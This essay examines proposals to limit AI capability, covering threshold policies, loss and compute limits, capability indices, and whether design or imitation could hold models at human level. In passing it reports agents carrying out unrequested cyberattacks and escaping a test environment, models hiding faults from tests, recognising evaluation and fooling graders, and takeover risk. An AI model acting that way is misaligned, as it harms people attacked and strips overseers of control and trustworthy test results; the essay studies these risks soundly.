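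A cap on skill alone is therefore insufficient, but it would still help. Systems with no more than human skill would have to use methods that people could understand and might have thought of themselves, so people would have a better chance of spotting and countering those methods than a superintelligence's.

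## The case for limits that rise as safeguards improve

Some people who doubt that AI can or should stop at human level still propose temporary limits, set as a series of capability thresholds. Developers would have to stay below each threshold until they could show that their safeguards were good enough to go further. This would leave open how capable AI may eventually be allowed to become, though someone would have to decide what counts as good enough.

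### Thresholds inside the companies

AI companies already have such rules. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as the first of its kind. Before the Paris AI summit in early 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to safety and security plans. Newton (2026) writes in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that most of Anthropic's leading rivals have copied its policy in some form, and that the policy's purpose is to limit the training and release of more powerful systems as they gain new abilities.

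In such a framework, a company names a dangerous ability, chooses a test for it, and says which safeguards it will add if a model reaches a certain score. Google DeepMind does this for misuse, and OpenAI followed a similar pattern when it tightened security for Astra in August.

A threshold like this caps capability only until the company has the safeguards. The company may then continue, even if the model is far better than any person at the ability in question. The company also writes its own rules, and Anthropic has said governments need to enforce transparency about these plans.

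### From buying time to limiting intelligence

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to pace this work deliberately. They wanted the option to slow down, because competition makes it hard for any company or country to do so alone, but they didn't propose a limit or a condition for going faster.

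A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested some numbers in *How to pace the US frontier*, which has four tentative options for American regulation.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Use all their computing power to run existing models for customers | They could stockpile training data for later, and people could keep making models more efficient to run |
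| Compute shares | Use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable | Most of the extra time comes early, when AI is less capable and the time is worth less |
| Older models only | Use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research |
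| Risk limit | Keep the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control below a maximum, such as 1% a month | The estimates are subjective, and companies would put pressure on the assessors |

The risk limit is closest to a limit that rises with safeguards, because a company could advance as soon as independent assessors judged it safe enough. The nine-month rule also lets more capable models into AI research over time, but it does so whether or not safeguards have improved.

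The 1% figure comes from an example in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project supposes that the United States, acting alone, could reduce this to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1% a month, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months:

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 17} \approx 0.40.$$

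A longer slowdown would need a lower monthly limit to keep the total risk the same. Even a precise limit can allow a great deal of risk. The AI Futures Project calls even 1% "enormously high", since American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined the call to slow down. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

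Amodei wanted companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators with employee-like access to confirm that they had. Democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers most need to study. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work now could greatly reduce the risk.

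Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines possible legislation, including "speed limits" to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as wanting to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), the company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that period could grow. The AI Futures Project's nine months is about twenty times as long.

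Waiting periods limit how fast AI improves but not how capable it can become. A company that waited 14 days between steps could eventually reach any level. Thresholds would limit the level too, but someone has to define what they measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capabilities but hadn't named a concrete metric.

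Newton reports that several speakers at The Curve, an October conference in Berkeley for laboratory executives, officials and non-profit leaders, said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. The conference rules prevented him from naming the speakers, who gave few details. Newton suggests that a limit might restrict the use of frontier models in AI research, the computing power available to a system, the number of copies it may run, or the release of models above a certain level. A strict version would amount to a ban on superhuman systems. He adds that nobody yet has the means to enforce any of these limits.

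OpenAI's leaders then proposed a way to measure the level. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases Pachocki, who had already written in September that OpenAI would hold back from scaling up its models when necessary but couldn't establish formal safety bars alone. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this as a proposal for limits on the whole industry.

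Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*:

1. There should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits can loosen as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow.
2. Developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards.

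Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

### Why good goals might not be enough

Altman and Brockman want limits even if researchers solve alignment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." They also say AI should preserve people's agency and freedom.

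Alignment gives a system the right goals, but it doesn't make the system's plans understandable. Suppose a perfectly aligned system proposes a redesign of the world's energy supply that no human team can follow. The plan may be excellent, but people can't properly compare it with the alternatives or tell whether they would still want it if they knew its consequences. They can only reject it or approve it on trust, like the boss in Aguirre's example who keeps clicking "yes".

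Obedience alone does not prove that people control an AI system. A perfectly aligned system would arguably try to keep people in charge by explaining its plans as well as it could, offering real choices and stopping when told to. That would give people a kind of control, but only for as long as the system cooperated, and they would have to rely on its own simplified explanations. They would also have trouble confirming that it was perfectly aligned.

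If people's understanding is the problem, however, better alignment isn't enough to justify raising the limit. People would also need to get better at following what AI does, perhaps with help from other AI systems they had good reason to trust. This is why it matters that Altman and Brockman tie the limit to human abilities as well as to safeguards. Tying it to human abilities also makes the limit harder to define, since it would rise whenever people's AI tools improved.

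### Brakes and green lights

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues more generally for being able to stop. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He says safe development depends on safety progress (the ability to develop new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast the danger), and capability restraint (the ability to hold development back when safety requires it).

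If developers at some point need more time to make the next generation of systems safe, they must either slow down or build it unsafely. This would still be true if AI did most of the safety research, as Shah and colleagues expect, because the AI would need time too. Carlsmith thinks arguments about restraint sometimes don't address this directly enough. Opponents of restraint who accept that this situation could realistically arise need a plan for it.

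Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". Unlike a permanent cap, which needs only red-lighting, a rising limit needs both. Green-lighting may be especially difficult between countries, because an international body would have to evaluate systems without making its members share their algorithms and other secrets. Governments could start with a halt and work out the approval process later, but Carlsmith warns that they might need that process quite soon if the halt didn't stay fully effective for long.

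He therefore emphasizes "building the brakes", or creating the option to stop before anyone is sure that stopping is necessary. The July letter asked for much the same thing. He also warns that restraint could concentrate power in a few hands, give ground to authoritarian governments, provoke a backlash, or build up an "overhang" of progress that later arrives faster than society can adapt to it. A rising limit could cause this last problem repeatedly if developers had the next system ready and released it as soon as they were allowed to.

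### What the milestones have to do

Supporters of a human-level cap rely on people's long experience of dealing with other people. A rising limit eventually gives up this protection, because it allows superhuman systems once the safeguards are judged adequate. Safety then depends on the quality of the milestones for raising the limit, and a bad one could let through a system that nobody can control.

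They would also have to get the decision right many times. If evaluators have a probability $p$ of wrongly approving each step, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each approval to raise the limit has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten steps is about 18%. Not every wrong approval would lead to a disaster. Smaller steps would give people a better chance to notice a mistake and recover from it, but they would require more approvals. The errors might also not be independent, since a model that could hide its faults from one test might be able to hide them from the next.

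Altman and Brockman suggest monitorability as the condition for the first threshold. This is a sensible start because people can't correct behaviour they can't see, but seeing a problem doesn't guarantee that they can stop it in time. The condition may also already be hard to meet. In September, Mowshowitz described Astra's lack of monitorability as alarming. If he was right, OpenAI already had a model that might fail the condition when its leaders proposed it.

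Unlike a human-level cap, a rising limit can start from where AI is now, which is a big practical advantage. Developers could keep existing models that a strict human-level cap would rule out, provided the safeguards were good enough, and wouldn't have to give up the later benefits of superhuman AI forever. If nobody ever met the next milestone, the limit would in effect be permanent. Supporters of the two approaches could therefore agree to stop at the same point and disagree only about what would justify starting again.

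### Limits without numbers

Altman and Brockman's critics doubt that their proposal would stop anything. Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as their post. Landymore (2026) mocks Altman for worrying about progress that his company is helping to drive, in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

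Downes is right about the two principles as they stand. If a limit has no starting value and can rise whenever safeguards are "sufficient", a company can train almost any model and say it is within the limit. The rule has force only if some possible test result would make a company stop.

Altman and Brockman argue that the limits have to be shared, because otherwise careful companies will fall behind, and that society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. On this view, choosing a common measure comes before agreeing on a numerical limit. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

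According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". Together with Anthropic's six-week delay, this is some evidence that companies will hold back without a fixed numerical limit. But each company decided for itself when to stop, so neither case shows that the company would accept a limit set by someone else.

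Proposing a principle before a number is reasonable, but Downes's criticism stands until there is a number or a test that a model could fail. The AI Futures Project came up with provisional figures in about a week, so thinking of a limit seems easier than getting companies to agree on one, especially companies whose models are already close to it.

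## Whether the level can be set in advance by compute, loss or test scores

A number can serve as a human-level cap only if developers know before training roughly how capable a model at that limit will be. The three main candidates are the compute used in training, the loss reached in pretraining, and the finished model's scores on a set of tests. Developers can set compute almost exactly and forecast loss fairly well, but neither measures ability relative to humans. Test scores are closer to what a cap should limit, but developers can't measure them until the model exists.

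### Training compute

For a standard language model, the number of operations in pretraining is about

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text and $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. A model that uses a trillion parameters would reach $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A company can do this sum before it starts, so under a rule like Aguirre's, which limits training compute, it would know in advance whether a planned run was allowed.

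*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. Large training runs need large amounts of scarce chips and energy, which governments can track. For several years, "scaling laws", formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, also let researchers roughly predict what a run would produce.

The formulas go out of date whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year, which means that developers can reach the same ability with a sixth of the computation they needed a year earlier. To hold ability at the level that $C_0$ operations bought at the start, a regulator would have to lower the threshold after $t$ years to

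$$C(t) = C_0 \times 6^{-t}.$$

A threshold of $10^{26}$ that fell sixfold a year would be about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two. The regulator would also need to know how fast efficiency was improving. If it were actually improving tenfold a year, the threshold after two years would be nearly three times too high.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far fewer operations, according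 to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A licensing threshold at $10^{26}$ would therefore have missed most of that year's Claude models.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compute and capability, because an operation used for it can add much more ability than one used for pretraining. In late 2024, developers found better ways to train "reasoning" models, which write out their working before they answer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance to about a tenth. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, and supposes that the model cost around $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training would perform as well overall. If regulators counted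 only total operations, they would treat the second model as about a ninth the size of the first, although it was just as able.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That is a reason to consider limiting a company's total computation, including its experiments to find better algorithms, but it doesn't make the size of one training run a good guide to what the resulting model can do.

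### How pretraining loss works

A limit on pretraining loss accounts for some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. If a company learns to predict text equally well with a sixth of the operations, the loss limit still applies at the same level of prediction. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, gave this as a reason to prefer loss to compute alone.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

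$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_t$ is the token in position $t$. If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. A probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The average, $L$, is the loss, or log-perplexity, and $e^L$ is the perplexity.

The same quantity measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that, with logarithms to base 2, the sum is the smallest number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions. This is why Pachocki thinks loss is so important. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

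The test text has to be new to the model, which could otherwise do well by having memorised it. OpenAI uses its own unpublished code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling this code "a very good held out", and another joking that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

Setting the loss is the easier part of capping a model's capability. Kaplan says researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can also measure loss during a training run and stop before it falls below a set limit.

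### OpenAI's published series

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives several of the values, and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives the one for GPT-4.5. If a model's loss is $L$, then $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that it gave to the correct next token.

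| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

On this measure, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT and one doing groundbreaking mathematics differ by only ten percentage points, so a small measurement error could greatly change how capable a model the limit allows.

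The loss has also fallen at very different speeds. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fits two connected straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model. Mowshowitz points out that there was little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

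Some of this pattern might come from the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and may not have corrected for the change. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

Ord has also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and found that the losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated. That makes it less likely that code alone explains the fall, though OpenAI's own models may be different.

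### Comparing one company with another

A limit shared by several companies needs a loss that means the same thing for each of them. At present it doesn't, partly because the average is per token and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 1,000-word passage, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,200 for each. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, the losses are

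$$\frac{1200}{1300} \approx 0.92 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1200}{1800} \approx 0.67.$$

The two models predict equally well, but the second would seem to be far ahead and would break a limit of 0.70. The real situation is similar. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. An unadjusted limit would therefore bind Anthropic first.

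The remedy is to divide the loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. Ivanov made this kind of adjustment, and several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying it wasn't hard.

A model's loss depends just as much on the test text. Code is full of repeated patterns, so a model will usually predict it better than it predicts a novel, and each company tests on its own private data. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that when Kaplan published Anthropic's curve next to OpenAI's, he warned that people could compare the curves' shapes but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The set would have to stay secret,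 because a company that had it could train on it to lower its loss or use it to learn how to keep its loss high.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

A capability index combines scores from many tests into one number. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI based on Ho and colleagues' method. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, places models and tests on the same scale. In a standard form of the theory, the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

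$$P_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Software searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Not every model has to take every test. An old model that took only easy tests can share a scale with a new one that took only hard tests, as long as the tests taken by other models overlap enough to connect the two.

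The numbers on this scale have no absolute meaning. The expected scores would stay the same if Epoch AI added 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if it multiplied them all by ten and divided every $a_b$ by ten. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points by convention. In its table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error for either, which suggests that these are the two points. The spacing also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, so going from 130 to 140 may be a bigger or smaller change in what a model can do than going from 140 to 150.

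So a score of 150 doesn't measure how a model compares with a skilled person. Testers could put people on the scale by giving them the same tests, but they would first have to decide what "human level" means. A limit on the index, like any cap on average performance, could also allow superhuman skill at hacking.

The choice of tests affects how fast models seem to improve. The best score on Epoch AI's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in two of three other measures. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. This may be because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like these.

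The index and the loss also give different dates for when progress sped up, 2024 for the index and 2026 for the loss. GPT-4's first version scores 125.8 on the index and GPT-5.2 scores 152.0. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and Llama 2-13B, a much weaker open-weight model from 2023. Yet OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

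### When the weaker model has the lower loss

Kaplan uses OpenAI's models to show how a loss limit could stop the wrong model. The scores here are those oaoage gives, and they come from Anthropic's version of the index. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, explains that this version relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
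| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. o3 also scores higher on Epoch AI's public index, so the order doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests. On that index, o3 scores 146.8 (range 143.9 to 148.9) and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 (range 131.4 to 139.3), and the ranges don't overlap.

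OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The effect was smaller in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Loss still matters. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation, giving a model knowledge that later training helps it use. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as o3, the result might have been stronger than either. A loss limit would at least have prevented that combination.

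Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its pretraining loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast.

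If that held for the leading companies, freezing the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says the result is far from certain to transfer. Companies in his data could improve both pretraining and later training, whereas companies under a loss limit would put all their effort into later training. They might then progress faster than half speed, or they might run out of improvements that don't need a better pretrained model.

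### What Kaplan and Pachocki say about the limits of loss

According to oaoage, Kaplan has three objections to a loss limit. The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. The second is that companies can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Researchers who use loss to compare experiments want it as low as possible, but a company under a loss limit would benefit from a higher figure. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

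Auditors would catch anything that crude. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give the model extra training to bring out abilities its developer may have hidden. Auditors would find it harder to judge a company that had begun training its models to predict several tokens at once, since it might have good technical reasons for doing so. Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most alternatives.

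Kaplan's third objection is that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Such training can reward a model for fooling the grader. According to Lorica, he also worries that companies would use the waiting time to find better ways to train, which would build up the kind of overhang Carlsmith warns about.

Pachocki had already raised some of these problems. Larsen and colleagues list four caveats in his post:

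- **Comparison.** Losses are hard to compare across companies.
- **Distance from practical tests.** A loss doesn't directly tell anyone which dangerous tasks a model can do.
- **Progress outside pretraining.** Loss misses it. This includes the benefit of letting a model reason at length before it answers, which, overfeed.news notes, doesn't reduce its perplexity.
- **Unknown floor.** Nobody knows how low the loss can go.

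The last caveat matters because even a perfect reader could not predict all of a text, so loss has a floor above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 removed 35% of the avoidable loss, meaning the part above the floor, but if the floor is 0.65, it removed 56%. The same loss limit could therefore come early in the course of progress or near its end.

Pachocki's proposal for common limits rests on "perplexity and other measurements". He and Kaplan disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether it is enough. Kaplan proposes tracking a model's overall capability together with its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep helping outside evaluators audit its work. Kaplan admits the evidence is still preliminary and circumstantial.

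Tracking several measures would fix the problem with o3, because a rise in overall capability would count even if the loss didn't change. The other two measures are closer to what people fear from advanced AI than loss or an average score is. But all three describe models that already exist, so a company can more easily use them to tell when to stop than to predict what its next training run will produce.

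A loss limit set at today's level may also be too loose to keep AI at human level. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because it would slow progress.

### Which abilities appear at which loss

Lower loss tends to bring more general ability. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. But nobody has managed to forecast which abilities will arrive at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

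Part of the reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, while a new ability may depend on very few. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in a hard piece of reasoning, and a model goes from giving the right step a probability of 1% to giving it 90%. The average loss falls by only

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} \approx 0.00045,$$

about a fiftieth of one year's improvement at the slow rate before 2026. A change that small would be invisible on OpenAI's chart, even if it was the difference between failing and succeeding at the task.

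Small improvements in accuracy per step also produce large jumps in success on long tasks. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. Real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so the jump may be less sharp, but the probability of correcting them may also rise quickly.

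Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he writes, in a passage Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He adds that companies may not be testing for them yet. He also expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being evaluated, which would make test results harder to trust.

A developer can partly address this by training in small steps and testing after each one. This works for abilities that improve gradually and that testers have thought to look for, but it would reveal others only after the model had them. Testers may also have little time to prepare. The loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the rate METR calculated for the years before 2026, but less than five months at the new rate.

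## Whether design or imitation can hold a model at human level

Developers can't yet predict a model's abilities from its compute or loss, so they might look for a kind of model that could never pass human level, however long they trained it. Its architecture might rule out some kinds of thinking, or it might learn only by copying people and so never surpass them.

### What a transformer can't work out in one pass

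Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) before producing the next token. Each layer processes all the tokens at once. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps, which is a weakness when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

Given five cups on a table and a list of swaps, such as "second and fifth", a patient child can work out where each cup ends up by making the swaps one at a time, however long the list is. A transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read the list probably can't do this for lists of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that such a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input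 is. Following the cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. Most computer scientists believe NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so the result rests on a conjecture. A similar conjecture implies that the transformer can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets connects one place to another.

These limits largely disappear if the model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can record the order of the cups after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much a given number of intermediate tokens adds to what a model can compute, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) covers the case where that number is unlimited.

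| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, which probably excludes the one-way streets |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, including following the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |
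| No limit | Anything a computer can solve |

The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. They also show only that suitable parameters exist, which doesn't mean that training would find them.

None of these boundaries is at human level. TC⁰ includes multiplying two numbers of any length, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer that beats everyone at mental arithmetic in a single pass but loses track of cups that a child could follow. With a long enough chain of thought, the limit rises to everything a computer can do, which would not hold a model to human level. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so a large model might handle every list of swaps that anyone actually gives it.

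A developer could try to use the one-pass limit as a cap by forbidding intermediate steps. This would impair long reasoning, but the ban would be hard to maintain in an agent. An agent's notes and commands return to it as input and so work as a chain of thought, and any program it writes can do the sequential work on an ordinary processor.

### The argument that copying stops at human level

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that mostly comes from people, so it may seem that the model can at best match them. A little algebra supports this. Suppose $k$ people supply the training examples, and person $i$ would respond to situation $x$ with $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. If each person is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a perfect imitator learns the average of their behaviour, $\bar f$. Its expected score on any task is then the average of their scores:

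$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence*, a study of when models outperform the experts they learn from. They note that the result may fail if some people are more likely than others to supply examples of a given kind, as is the case with real text. Chemists write most of the chemistry and lawyers most of the law, so a model that copied whoever usually writes on a subject would be fairly good at both, which hardly any person is. Even faithful imitation can therefore give a model a wider range of skills than any one person has.

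Eliezer Yudkowsky raises another objection to the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that the task these models train on, predicting all the text on the internet, is harder than being a human. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that sees a product and has to predict what comes next must find its factors, which is enormously harder. Similarly, the author of a scientific paper can copy a measurement from an instrument, but a model has to work out what the instrument would have shown.

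This doesn't contradict the inequality, because under it the person who made the list gets a perfect score for writing the correct primes after each product, even though they started from the primes and couldn't have found them from the product. A perfect imitator would match what people wrote, which can take more skill than they needed to write it. But Yudkowsky's argument is about the target of training, and real models may fall well short of it. Very little text depends on factoring large numbers, so being unable to do it barely raises a model's average loss.

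### Chess models that beat their teachers

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could outplay the people it imitated. They took records of human games from Lichess, a chess site with about a billion games from the period they used. They trained three small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character of a game record. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to a certain limit, which was 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models didn't get a picture of the board, the rules of chess or the players' ratings. To estimate each model's rating, Zhang and colleagues had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

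The models that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The first was rated roughly 1450, so by the usual rating formula it should score about 93% of the points against a player rated 1000, who would have been among the best in its training data.

It reached that level only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks from a model's predictions. If the model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the software picks it with probability

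$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

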